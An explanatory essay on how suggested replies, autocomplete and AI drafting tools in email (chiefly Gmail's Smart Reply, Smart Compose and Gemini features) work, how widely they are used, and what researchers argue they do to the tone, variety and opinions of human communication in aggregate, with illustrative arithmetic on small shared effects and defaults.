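# What suggested replies and autocomplete do to human communication in aggregate

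## How suggested replies and autocomplete work, and who sees them

Suggested replies, autocomplete and drafting tools are features of email and messaging software that supply words for people to send. A suggested reply is a short, complete answer that the user can send with a single tap. For example, someone who receives the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" might see three buttons beneath it, one of which reads "Sure, I'll be there." Autocomplete, or predictive text, suggests how to continue a sentence as the person types. After "Look f", it might suggest "orward to seeing you", which the person can accept with a key press or a swipe. A drafting tool writes or rewrites a whole message from a short instruction, such as "Draft a professional follow-up and thank-you for the interview."

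For all of these features, the defaults a user gets without choosing include whether suggestions appear and how they are worded. Users can usually turn suggestions on or off in the settings, but there is no setting for the wording. A person who taps a suggestion instead of typing is picking from sentences whose possible wording someone else decided in advance.

These features are also common outside Gmail. Apple's iPhone keyboard has suggested next words above the keys since 2014, and Apple later added suggested replies and rewriting tools to its mail and messaging apps. Microsoft's Outlook suggests replies and predicts text, and Meta's WhatsApp has a tool that rephrases a message before the user sends it. But Google has described how its systems work in published papers, and most of the figures on use come from Gmail.

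### Smart Reply, step by step

Google announced its first suggested replies, called Smart Reply, in November 2015. They appeared in Inbox by Gmail, an email app that Google ran alongside Gmail. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system worked. The work began with a study of several million emails and their replies, which found that about a quarter of the replies had 20 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a punctuation mark). Replies that short are a nuisance to type on a phone, and a system seemed to have a fair chance of predicting them.

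Every incoming email first passes through a small neural network, the trigger, which estimates the probability that the recipient will answer from a phone. It uses the words of the message and subject line, along with social signals such as whether the sender is in the recipient's address book and whether the recipient has answered that sender before. Promotions and automatic notices should fall below the threshold, as should open-ended questions and sensitive topics. In 2016 about 11% of messages passed it. Kannan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to trigger slightly too often, because an unused suggestion does so little harm. That is true for one user glancing at one email, but it considers only the user's attention and leaves out any effect on what people send.

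For the messages that pass, a second and larger network scores possible replies by how probable each one is, given the incoming message. The network is an LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. If *o* is the original message and *r* a reply consisting of the tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, the score is

P(*r* | *o*) = P(*r*₁ | *o*) × P(*r*₂ | *o*, *r*₁) × … × P(*r*ₘ | *o*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ₋₁)

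so that each token's probability depends on the message and on the part of the reply that comes before it. During training Google adjusted the network to give the highest possible probability to the replies that people had really sent. What the score captures, then, is how typical a reply would be across the users in the training data. A light correction lowers the score of replies that would suit almost any email, and for the meeting question this pushes "Yes!" out of the top ten.

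The network can suggest only sentences from a vetted set because, as Kannan and colleagues explain, a frequent reply may still be unfit to show. They give examples of what they wanted to keep out. "Your the best!" has a spelling mistake. "Thanks hon!" conveys a familiarity that would jar or offend in many situations. "Yup, got it thx" is too informal to sit beside the app's other features, and "Leave me alone" is rude. Few people would miss the first and last of these. But the middle two are perfectly good messages between people who write to each other that way, and the system rules them out before any user can pick them.

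Google built the set from the few million most frequent sentences in its email data, with identifying details removed. Software then grouped the sentences by intent, putting "Ha ha", "lol" and "Oh that's funny!" together. It started with about 100 groups that staff had defined by hand, each with a few examples, then extended those labels to sentences with similar wording and added new groups as it went. Human raters checked whether the leading sentences in each group belonged there. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, so selecting by frequency excludes a large share of what people write.

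In early trials at Google, "I love you" became a common suggestion for workplace email. The phrase was frequent enough in the data to serve as one of the hand-made starting groups. Google (2015) said that feedback from employees made the feature safe for work. In a 2018 press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems went wrong, a product director recalled that the prototype suggested "I love you" in reply to seemingly anything. The prototype also began to suggest "Sent from my iPhone" as a reply because so many emails end with it.

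The last stage chooses which three replies to show. The highest-scoring replies tend to be near-duplicates ("Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can be there", "Yeah, I'll be there"), so the system goes down the ranking and skips any reply with the same intent as one it has already chosen. If at least one of the top two is affirmative and none of the top three is negative, the system runs the scoring again on negative replies only and replaces the third reply with one of them. For the meeting question, it shows "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

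The rule exists because the network heavily favoured positive replies. Kannan and colleagues suspected that this bias came from email itself, where agreement may be more common and people may decline less directly than "I can't make it". They added the negative option "to give the user a real choice". Users sometimes took it. Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third, where the contrasting reply usually appeared. When Google turned off the whole diversity stage and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the acceptance rate (the share of displayed suggestions that users take) fell by about 7.5% of its former value.

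The system handled hundreds of millions of messages a day but drew on a fairly small stock of sentences. Its daily output consisted of about 12,900 distinct suggestions expressing 376 intents, and users sent 4,115 of those sentences. Kannan and colleagues fairly cite these numbers to show that five or ten canned answers would not have been enough. But if 11% of even 200 million messages got three suggestions each, the average sentence in the stock was suggested about five thousand times a day.

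A year later Google replaced the scoring network with a much faster one, which Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, describe. The new network turned the email and each candidate reply into lists of numbers and scored how well the two lists matched. Left uncorrected, it had the opposite fault to its predecessor and preferred long, specific replies. For "Did you manage to print the document?" it came up with "It's printed" and "I have printed it". The engineers therefore added a bonus for replies that are common in general:

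final score = match score + α × log P(*reply*)

where P(*reply*) is the reply's probability in ordinary usage, whatever the incoming message, and α sets the size of the bonus. With the bonus the suggestions became "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't". Acceptance rose from 67% of the old system's rate to 88%, and further changes later took it past the old system. Google tuned α in live experiments on users. The more generic wording won because people tapped it more often, and nobody had to hold the view that generic wording was better.

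### Autocomplete as the writer types

Smart Compose, the autocomplete feature that Google introduced in Gmail in May 2018, suggests text while a person is writing. It makes a new prediction at almost every keystroke, whereas Smart Reply runs only once, when an email arrives, and can't help someone start a new message or write more than a line. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that at least nine in ten predictions had to arrive within 60 milliseconds so that the words would seem to appear instantly.

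The model predicts the next words from what the user has typed so far, the subject line, the email that the user is answering, the date and time, and the user's locale. It can therefore suggest "Good evening" late in the day and "behaviour" to a writer in Britain. If the user types "Y" in reply to "Do you want tea?", the model suggests "es please", but in reply to "Thank you!" it suggests "ou're welcome". The model isn't limited to a fixed list of sentences, though Google can drop offensive or otherwise unwanted words while the model searches for a suggestion. In tests, the model suggested a follow-up with "him" after "I am meeting an investor next week", and one with "her" after the same sentence about a nurse. Google then removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

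Smart Reply shows three options side by side. Smart Compose shows only the top continuation, and only when the model's confidence in it passes a threshold. Confidence is the continuation's log-probability, adjusted for length so that longer phrases are not at a disadvantage. Google sets the threshold based on how often it wants suggestions to appear. Suggestions therefore cluster where writing is already predictable.

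Autocomplete's predictions often differ from what the person would have written. Chen and colleagues compared suggestions with the text of real emails. For one of the compact models suited to live use, one-word suggestions matched the writer's next word 85% of the time, but five-word suggestions matched in full only 32% of the time. Most suggestions were short, and many mismatches must be trivial. Still, a person who accepts a five-word suggestion will often send different words from the ones they would have typed alone.

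Smart Compose also had an early form of personalization, the fitting of suggestions to the way a particular user already writes. For each user Google trained a small, simple model on the emails that person had sent over the past few months, and blended it with the shared one:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

The weight α sets how much a user's personal model contributes to the suggestions. At zero, everyone gets the same global model. Accuracy was highest at about 0.4, which gives the global model more weight than the personal one. Given the words "Will this work for sm", the global model suggested "all group?", while the blended model suggested "artcompose?" for a user who evidently worked on the product. After launch, blending raised the acceptance rate by about 6% relative to its previous value.

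### What language models changed

Smart Reply could suggest only sentences that many people had already written, and Smart Compose could extend a phrase but not plan a message. Recent large language models can write a new reply to a particular email and compose a full draft from a one-line instruction.

Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the January 2026 announcement that brought such tools to ordinary accounts, gives the example of a user organising a family gathering. An aunt writes to ask whether she should bring cake instead of pie. Suggested Replies, the successor to Smart Reply, drafts an answer "in your tone and style" from the context of the conversation, and the user can edit it or send it as it is. A list of frequent sentences would not contain a good answer to the aunt's question. Google presumably keeps the new replies polite through the training and instructions it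 gives Gemini, its family of language models, and these are much harder to inspect than a list.

The same announcement made "Help me write", Gmail's drafting tool, free for everyone. Gmail's head of product, Blake Barnes, told reporters that the software learns a user's style, typical greetings and sign-offs from past emails (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*). In 2017 Google was already promising a simpler kind of matching, in which a person who was "more of a 'thanks!' than a 'thanks.' person" would see the version with the exclamation mark. That system chose between finished sentences, while the new one composes the whole message. Even if users like the results, their writing may not stay varied.

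### How many people use them

The oldest figure, and one of the best documented, comes from Kannan and colleagues (2016), who reported that Smart Reply assisted with 10% of all replies sent from Inbox on mobile devices. By May 2017 that share was 12%, according to *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail* (Bullock, 2017), Google's announcement that the feature was coming to the main Gmail apps. In September 2018, after a much wider release, Business Insider, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the figure at 10% of responses. Gmail had over 1.4 billion users at the time. The 2018 figure also came from Google, but the press accounts do not make clear which responses it covers.

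In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) make the larger claim that algorithmic responses made up 12% of all messages sent through Gmail as of 2017, or about 6.7 billion emails a day. An earlier version of the paper (Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2021) gives a source for each figure. For the 12%, it cites Bullock, who was writing only about replies sent from phones in one app. For the 6.7 billion, it cites a 2018 article on the news site Mashable rather than a Google publication.

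The figure of 6.7 billion suggested replies a day is also doubtful because it implies so much mail. If it were 12% of Gmail's traffic, Gmail users would have been sending some 56 billion messages a day. Chen and colleagues put Gmail's users in 2019 at more than 1.5 billion, so each account would have averaged about 37 messages a day, including four or five suggested replies, even though many accounts are dormant or only receive mail. Chen and colleagues also quote an estimate of 281 billion emails a day worldwide, and a fifth of that could conceivably have come from Gmail. But that total includes newsletters and automatic notices, and a rate measured on phone replies cannot be applied to them. The 6.7 billion figure is therefore best set aside, but the finding that between a tenth and an eighth of mobile replies began as suggestions still holds for the app where Google measured the rate.

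Google has reported the use of autocomplete in characters rather than messages. *Smart Compose comes to Pixel 3 and four new languages* reports that the feature saved over one billion characters of typing a week, when it was on the web and only just reaching phones. Spread over more than a billion users, that is less than one character each per week. Some people would have accepted many suggestions and most none, but the average suggests that autocomplete was not yet writing a large part of the world's email.

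Gmail had three billion users by January 2026, when Suggested Replies and "Help me write" became free, but not all of them had the new tools, because the release began in the United States and in English. Google has published little on how often people accept what the newer tools write. Munis reports an internal figure that 70% of enterprise users who used "Help me write" in Gmail or Google Docs took the suggestion. A high figure is unsurprising because these users had asked for a draft, and it measures the share of users who took a suggestion rather than the share of drafts accepted. It is not comparable with the 10% and 12% from earlier years, which are shares of all the mobile replies people sent, most of them by users who had not asked for help.

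### Who gets them without asking

In August 2018, during Smart Reply's first year on the web, Associated Press' *Useful Or Creepy?* noted that Gmail users could turn off the suggestions on their phones but not in the new web version. The following month, Google said it would make them optional on desktop too. *Gmail's Smart Replies Are Going to Become Optional on Desktop* (Price, 2018) mentions criticism of replies that missed the tone of an email or the context of a request.

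In Gmail, a broader setting called smart features now controls both Smart Reply and Smart Compose, and its default depends on where the user lives. According to Google's help pages for users and administrators, smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and on by default everywhere else. For organisations that use Workspace, Google's paid suite for businesses and schools, the default depends on where the organisation's domain is based. An administrator can choose a different default for an organisation, and each user can override it.

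Google gives data-related reasons for this arrangement. The features have to process the contents of people's mail, and the company names consent as its legal basis for doing so in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Google's *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail*, which introduced a single choice covering all such features, cites user research and regulators' emphasis on data choices that people can understand. These explanations don't address how suggestions affect the way people write. Germans and Americans start from opposite defaults because of privacy law, and any resulting difference in their emails is a by-product.

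Smart features may sometimes be on in the EU despite Google's statement that they are off there. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, found them on in one of his own accounts. One account is weak evidence, and an old setting or a forgotten click could explain it.

In the latest extension, Google (2026) began giving the drafting tool "Help me write" to all Workspace users aged 18 and over on 10 November 2026. It is on by default, though users or administrators can disable it, and it requires smart features to be enabled in Gmail. In Europe and Japan, the new default therefore reaches only people whose smart features are already on. The version in this release is not personalized, so its drafts do not imitate the user's style. Even when the tool is on, it writes only when the user asks, whereas suggested replies and autocomplete appear unasked.

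Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found a week after the extension that Gmail has no single switch for Gemini. Turning off Gmail's smart features removes suggested replies and autocomplete, but also the automatic sorting of mail into Primary, Social and Promotions tabs, and the cards that summarise parcels and travel bookings. Users who only dislike having sentences suggested to them therefore have to decide whether to give up the other features too.

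## The main views of what suggestions do to communication

Researchers and the companies that build these features hold four main views of how suggested wording affects the people who send and receive it. Some psychologists and computer scientists expect people who use the same assistant to write alike and, in time, to think alike. Others worry mainly that whoever controls the suggestions may be able to steer what people say and believe. A third, more optimistic view is that people hand over only the wording they don't care about and keep their own ideas. The companies and some researchers stress that suggestions help people who are short of time or find writing hard.

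### The 2020 research agenda

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) set out the programme that much of the research follows. It defines the term as communication between people in which software acts on someone's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to help that person reach a goal. The definition excludes conversations with Siri, which doesn't represent another person, and the ranking of posts in a news feed, which supports communication only indirectly. Earlier studies of email and chat had assumed that senders wrote their own messages and that recipients believed they had. A suggested reply breaks this assumption, usually without the recipient's knowledge.

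Their predictions about language start from alignment, psychologists' term for the way people in conversation pick up each other's words and constructions. Suggestions can affect alignment at two points. The sender reads three possible replies, which may prime certain words and ideas even if the sender taps none. The recipient then reads a message that software helped to word, and may reply in similar language.

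Hohenstein and Jung found in 2018 that suggested replies in text messaging were overly positive ("sounds great!"). Hancock and colleagues reasoned that both people in a conversation might therefore use more positive language in later messages. Given Gmail's size, they thought its suggestions could shift norms even among people who don't use them, and change the language over the long term. A spillover is an effect of suggestions on text that people type unaided or on people who saw no suggestions.

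They offered all this as a possibility. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), Hancock acknowledged that "maybe it's no big deal and it's what people would have said anyway". He also wondered whether the software would adapt when the pandemic made "Stay safe" a more common sign-off than "See you later". A system that learns from past email tends to suggest phrases that were common in it, so it could slow changes in language as well as cause them.

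Hancock and colleagues thought suggestions could either homogenize language, by hiding the differences between people and groups, or "balkanize" it. For example, if an organisation's software draws on the organisation's own vocabulary, members may sound more like one another and less like outsiders. The effect on variety therefore depends on who shares a set of suggestions, and it may differ between a company and a country.

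### Shared assistants and the loss of variety

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, make the broadest case for concern. Their article, an opinion piece in the journal Trends in Cognitive Sciences, is about convergence, in which the texts of different people become more alike. (The literature usually calls this homogenization.)

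The argument begins with how language models learn. A model trained to predict the next word learns the frequent patterns in its data and smooths over rare expressions and minority ways of speaking. Further training on human ratings makes the answers more helpful but narrows their style. Both stages pull the output toward the language and outlook of affluent, English-speaking populations, which the data overrepresent. Hundreds of millions of people then use the same few models, and the output becomes part of what people read and write. People pick up some of its habits, and developers train the next models on the resulting text, so the original bias grows stronger with each round.

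People who never use the tools would feel the effect too. Sourati, quoted in The Brighter Side of News' *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think*, says that someone whose neighbours all speak in a certain way would "feel a pressure to align with them". This spillover differs from the one Hancock and colleagues described. People would conform because the common style had come to seem more credible, even if they had not just read an example of it.

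Sourati and colleagues think losing variety does practical harm. Groups whose members approach a problem in different ways can outperform groups of the most able individuals, and new ideas often come from combining very different ones. Style also carries information about the writer. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may start to leave out articles and auxiliary verbs, repeat themselves and misspell words. An assistant that tidied their writing would hide these early signs.

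Similar worries go back to Plato, who feared that writing would weaken memory. Sourati and colleagues argue that language models differ from schools, books and search engines, which supply material that each person must still absorb and adapt. That effort makes the result personal, whereas a language model supplies the finished wording and often the reasoning behind it. They compare this to people recalling an event together, who reinforce the details that someone mentions and forget the rest. A shared assistant could have that effect on millions of people at once. Sourati and colleagues also grant that too much variety makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against nonstandard dialects.

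The argument applies to email most directly in its claims about wording. Its claims about reasoning rest largely on chatbots that people ask to solve problems or produce ideas, and that use differs greatly from tapping a suggested reply like "Sounds good!" It would also take time for writing alike to lead to thinking alike, and Sourati and colleagues list the long-term cognitive effects of relying on language models as an open question.

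### Who sets the direction

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) start from research on defaults, which has found that people tend to take the option a designer has made convenient. They argue that software may shift opinions in the same way if it makes some opinions easier to express than others, and they call this latent persuasion.

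Unlike ordinary persuasion, latent persuasion doesn't require someone to write a message to convince a particular audience. A language model may be biased by accident, its biases may vary with the user and the product, and even its developers may be unaware of them. An operator could also bias a model deliberately and sell the influence to commercial or political interests. Naaman, who worked on both the 2020 agenda and this study, calls deliberate bias "a very plausible scenario" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

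Jakesch and colleagues consider three ways in which a suggestion might change a writer's mind. It might supply an argument the writer had not thought of. The writer might defer to it as to a knowledgeable partner. Or it might work through behaviour, because a writer who accepts a sentence has expressed its view, and people without firm attitudes partly infer their opinions from what they do. This third route requires neither a good argument nor trust in the software, since the writer may accept the sentence just because it is convenient.

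*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes how autocomplete changes the process of writing. In the classical account, a writer searches memory for an idea, puts it into words and then judges the result. With autocomplete, a suggestion often arrives before the writer has found an idea. Judging suggestions becomes a central activity, and the writer then elaborates an idea that came from the software. Because writers can edit or refuse any suggestion, the text still feels like their own. As Naaman puts it in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

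Even a weak leaning could matter in aggregate because people use these tools repeatedly, millions share the same model, and others read what they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, covers issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, though, the influence may not matter much in a banal email.

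That concession covers a great deal of everyday mail, but a suggestion can set a norm for how people write without expressing any opinion, political or otherwise. Hancock and colleagues discuss a browser extension, aimed at women, that flagged "sorry" and "I think" as words that undermine a message. In their view, the extension made a brasher style the "right" way of speaking.

### What people hand over and what they keep

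Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, objects to inferring that people think the same things from evidence that they use the same phrases. People can express one idea in many ways, and two texts with similar wording can make opposite points.

Burtch's explanation is that people who ask an assistant for help delegate whatever they don't specify, so those parts converge on the assistant's defaults while the parts they do specify stay varied. He developed the idea from code that contestants wrote for programming competitions. The code became more alike on the surface, while the approaches stayed diverse. For example, a programmer may tell the assistant which method to use but not which random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a computation repeatable. More and more programs now use 42 as the seed, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel that was already popular with programmers.

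In email, this would mean that a person who asks a drafting tool to turn down an invitation because of a family visit has already decided what to say. The refusal might open with "Thank you so much for thinking of me", as might thousands of others, but each would still give the writer's own reason. Most of the convergence would then be in things the writers had no preference about.

Burtch accepts that ideas can also converge when people leave the approach to the model. A developer who wants a bug fixed may not care how, and people may defer to a model that they think knows better. He expects more convergence of ideas in routine work, where people have little incentive to be original, than in contests that reward originality. Much email is routine work, so his argument gives less reason to expect ideas to stay diverse in ordinary messages than in the code he studied. The argument is even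 harder to apply to suggested replies, because the user specifies nothing in advance and the buttons supply the answer as well as its wording.

### The help that suggestions give

The makers of these tools present them mainly as a way to save effort. In its January 2026 announcement, Google put "Help me write" and Suggested Replies under the heading "Get things done faster".

Beyond the time saved, defenders of suggestions argue that many messages exist only to settle something, such as whether a meeting will take place, and that neither side loses much if a stock sentence settles it. Politeness already depends heavily on set phrases, and a ready-made refusal can save someone from having to work out how to decline without giving offence.

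People who find writing hard stand to gain the most. For someone with a motor impairment, every keystroke can take effort, and someone writing in a second language may not know whether a request sounds polite or curt. Bhat and colleagues worry about the tools' influence, but they also list promised benefits, including faster writing, fewer grammatical errors, help getting started and wider access to polished prose. In the 2020 agenda, Hancock and colleagues warned that laws requiring people to disclose their use of AI could overburden senders who rely on assistive technology. A 2021 study from Hancock's laboratory, by Goldenthal and colleagues, examined the accessibility of these tools and appears in Stanford Social Media Lab's *AI Mediated Communication*.

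The makers of these tools answer convergence with personalization. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google says that "Help me write" can now mimic the user's writing style. Matching each person's tone could preserve differences in style, but not necessarily in what people say, because two users could receive the same answer in different tones.

Suggestions may not even save time, because people need time to read and judge them. Jakesch and colleagues note that designers traditionally kept suggestions short for this reason. According to Scientific American, many people find it slower to assess and rewrite suggested text than to write their own.

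### Which views can be true together

Suggestions can help each person who uses them and still have any of the other effects. According to USC Dornsife, the researchers who warn of convergence grant that language models can make writing easier and help people communicate clearly. In an example Hancock gave Stanford HAI, a young black woman might overcome prejudice by using a tool that gives her job application the authoritative style of an older white man. But she would lose some self-expression, and her application would reinforce the privileged status of that style.

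Convergence and direction are separate effects, though they can easily occur together. Suppose the people in an office sign off their emails in ways that range from curt to effusive. If suggestions make everyone's sign-off warmer by the same amount, the average tone changes but the variety remains. If they pull both extremes toward the middle, variety falls and the average tone stays the same. Both effects occur if everyone accepts the same warm sign-off. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats reduced diversity, steering toward a model's viewpoints and the loss of culturally distinct expression as aspects of the same phenomenon. But a personalized assistant could also steer people without making them converge, by pushing them in different directions.

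Burtch and Sourati et al. can both be right about wording. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about a large study of written texts, describes styles growing more similar while the overall meaning stays the same, which fits both views. The two views differ on whether people's thinking also becomes more similar.

Burtch's account conflicts more sharply with that of Bhat and colleagues. Burtch assumes that people know what they want to say and leave the phrasing to the software, whereas Bhat and colleagues describe writers who often haven't decided what they think when the suggestion appears. Each account may fit some people. Someone who has long opposed the death penalty may accept some suggested phrasing without changing that opinion, while someone who has never thought about standardized testing may accept an opinion along with the words.

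### Where the views part

One disagreement is over whether suggestions change the tone of messages at all. Hancock's prediction holds only if suggestions make messages more positive than they would otherwise be. If people tap only what they were about to type, the tone stays the same. Another disagreement is over how much writing converges among people who use the same assistant. Sourati and colleagues expect convergence across most kinds of writing, Burtch expects it mainly in the details that people leave open, and the assistants' makers promise that personalization will preserve each user's style.

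Ideas do not necessarily change in the same way as wording, and the two can even move in opposite directions. *Impersonal Statements*, a study of American college admissions essays, reports that wording became more varied while ideas became more uniform. People can also send opinions they do not hold, so a change in what they write does not prove a change in what they believe. Jakesch and colleagues make the stronger claim that writers' own attitudes shift.

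The arguments differ in how long they require an effect to last. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably transient. Their warning about society could still hold, because people who use an assistant every day would undergo the shift repeatedly. The fear that people will come to think alike, however, depends on habits that persist when the assistant is off.

Measurement alone cannot settle whether convergence is bad. *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a review that pools earlier studies, suggests that convergence may outlast the use of the tool, but describes it as a reorganization of creative diversity, not a loss of creativity. Burtch argues that uniformity may be acceptable in ordinary conditions but still leave everyone with the same blind spot. In code, the blind spot might be an error that many programs share. The equivalent in thank-you notes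 and replies about meetings is less clear.

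## How a small influence on each message adds up

A large collection of emails can become a good deal warmer and more uniform while the change in any one person's mail stays too small to notice. Simple arithmetic shows how, first for tone and then for variety.

### The average tone

Software usually scores the sentiment of a text on a scale from -1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). A suggestion changes the tone of someone's mail only if the person accepts it, and only by as much as it differs from what the person would otherwise have typed. Across many messages, then,

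average shift = *a* × *d* + spillover

where *a* is the share of messages in which the sender accepts a suggestion and *d* is the average difference in sentiment between those suggestions and the words they replaced. Spillover is averaged over all messages too.

In an experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, suggested replies made up about 14% of the messages. If each one were warmer by *d* = 0.3, a modest figure invented for illustration, average warmth would rise by 0.14 × 0.3, or about 0.04, before any spillover. This average combines a 0.3 increase in 14 of every 100 messages with no change in the rest.

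Nobody could detect a shift of 0.04 in one person's mail, because sentiment varies widely from message to message. If the typical variation is 0.4 (also invented), chance alone moves the average of 100 messages up or down by about 0.04, as much as the shift itself. It moves the average of a million messages by only about 0.0004, a hundredth of the shift. Real averages vary more than that, because holidays and bad news affect many people's messages in the same week, but the shift would still stand out against a suitable comparison group.

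If people tap only suggestions that match what they were about to type, *d* is zero, no matter how often they use the buttons. In *Technohybridism*, a theoretical paper on how machine-made wording becomes normal, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) call this the reproduction of existing language, as opposed to its transformation.

### Why a shared influence does not cancel

Many things affect the tone of a message, such as a bad night's sleep or a curt email from someone else. These influences push different writers in different directions, so they mostly cancel out in a large group. If each of *n* writers receives an independent push of typical size σ, the average push has a typical size of σ/√*n*. With a σ of 0.3 and a million writers, that is 0.0003.

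The result changes if the pushes are even slightly related. When any two writers' pushes have a correlation of ρ, the typical size of the average becomes

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

and adding more writers can't bring it below σ√ρ. A correlation of only 0.01 leaves an average push of 0.03 among the same million writers, a hundred times the independent figure. Liapis and Panagopoulos make the same point without the algebra: people who draw on the same few models choose from the same candidates, so their choices tend to move the language in one direction.

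The best-known case of a tiny effect on a vast number of people is a Facebook experiment. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the news feeds of 689,003 users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every 10,000 they wrote. The smallest effect was a thousandth of a standard deviation. They calculated that even an effect that small would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's size.

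That total should be read with caution, because almost anything multiplied by Facebook's traffic is a large number. A large user base makes an effect easier to detect and means it reaches more people, but the average effect on each person is still small. The experiment also showed that people may have little say in this kind of influence. Verma wrote in the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

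An influence that reaches everyone is also hard to find by comparing individuals. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued that if a whole population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, comparing its sick and healthy members reveals only who is more susceptible. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Comparing its members would not reveal that smoking causes lung cancer, so researchers would need to look at a population that smoked less.

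If all Gmail users saw the same suggestions, comparing one user with another would reveal little about how the suggestions affect email in general. Researchers could compare Americans' email with that of Europeans, for whom Google leaves smart features off by default, but the two differ for many other reasons.

### Variety falls faster than use rises

The usual measure of convergence is mean pairwise similarity, the average similarity of all pairs of texts in a group. To calculate it, researchers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers from a language model, and compare the lists. If a share *p* of the texts is assisted, two texts picked at random are both unassisted with probability (1 − *p*)², both assisted with probability *p*², and otherwise one of each. The mean similarity is therefore

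(1 − *p*)² × S(human, human) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × S(human, assisted) + *p*² × S(assisted, assisted)

where each S is the average similarity for that kind of pair.

A realistic value for two human texts is 0.24. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) report this average in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, for petitions from before the site offered a drafting tool. The other two values are illustrative: 0.27 for a human text and an assisted one, and 0.40 for two assisted texts.

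| Share of texts assisted | Mean similarity | Rise from 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.247 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.295 | 0.055 |
| 100% | 0.400 | 0.160 |

Increasing use fivefold, from 10% to 50%, produces about eight times as much convergence. With these values, convergence simplifies to 0.06*p* + 0.10*p*², where *p* is the share of texts that are assisted. The squared term comes mainly from pairs in which both texts are assisted, which make up 1% of pairs at 10% use and 25% at 50% use.

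Trials with low use can therefore mislead. Suppose the assistant's style is so unusual that an assisted text and a human one have a similarity of only 0.22, lower than that between two human texts. At 10% use, mean similarity would fall by 0.002, and a researcher might conclude that the tool adds variety, but at 50% use mean similarity would rise by 0.03.

On the petition site, mean similarity rose by 0.056 when more than half of new petitions were AI-generated, close to the 0.055 in the table. This match is not a test of the formula, because other invented values fit equally well. Similarities of 0.24 for mixed pairs and 0.46 for assisted pairs also give a rise of 0.055 at half use, but at 10% use they give a rise of only 0.002 instead of 0.007. A single measurement at one level of use is therefore weak evidence of the effect at another.

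### Why people keep defaults

Both formulas depend on how many messages contain a suggestion, and that depends partly on how many people have suggestions switched on. Research on defaults suggests that many people will keep whatever setting they start with.

In an experiment on organ donation, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, and 42% agreed when not donating was the default. When there was no default, 79% agreed, so the opt-in default seems to have lowered agreement more than the opt-out default raised it. In a study of retirement saving, 86% of new employees joined a plan that enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports both sets of figures and notes that later research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

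In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 sets of results from studies that compared opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or by about 27 percentage points where people faced a yes-or-no choice. The default had a significant positive effect in 46 of the 58, had no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. Results varied widely, and chance differences between samples explained only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than elsewhere, and less well in environmental ones.

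Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why people stay with a default:

- **Endorsement:** people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- **Ease:** leaving a setting alone takes less effort than changing it.
- **Endowment:** people treat the default as what they already have, and giving it up feels like a loss. This is one source of what people commonly call inertia.

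Defaults had larger effects in studies where raters judged that people saw the default as a recommendation (endorsement) or as something they already had (endowment). The ease of keeping the default made no measurable difference, but few studies varied it, so this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter. In Gmail, turning off suggestions can also mean losing sorted tabs and parcel-tracking cards, so people give up more by leaving the default than they would by changing a tick box on a form.

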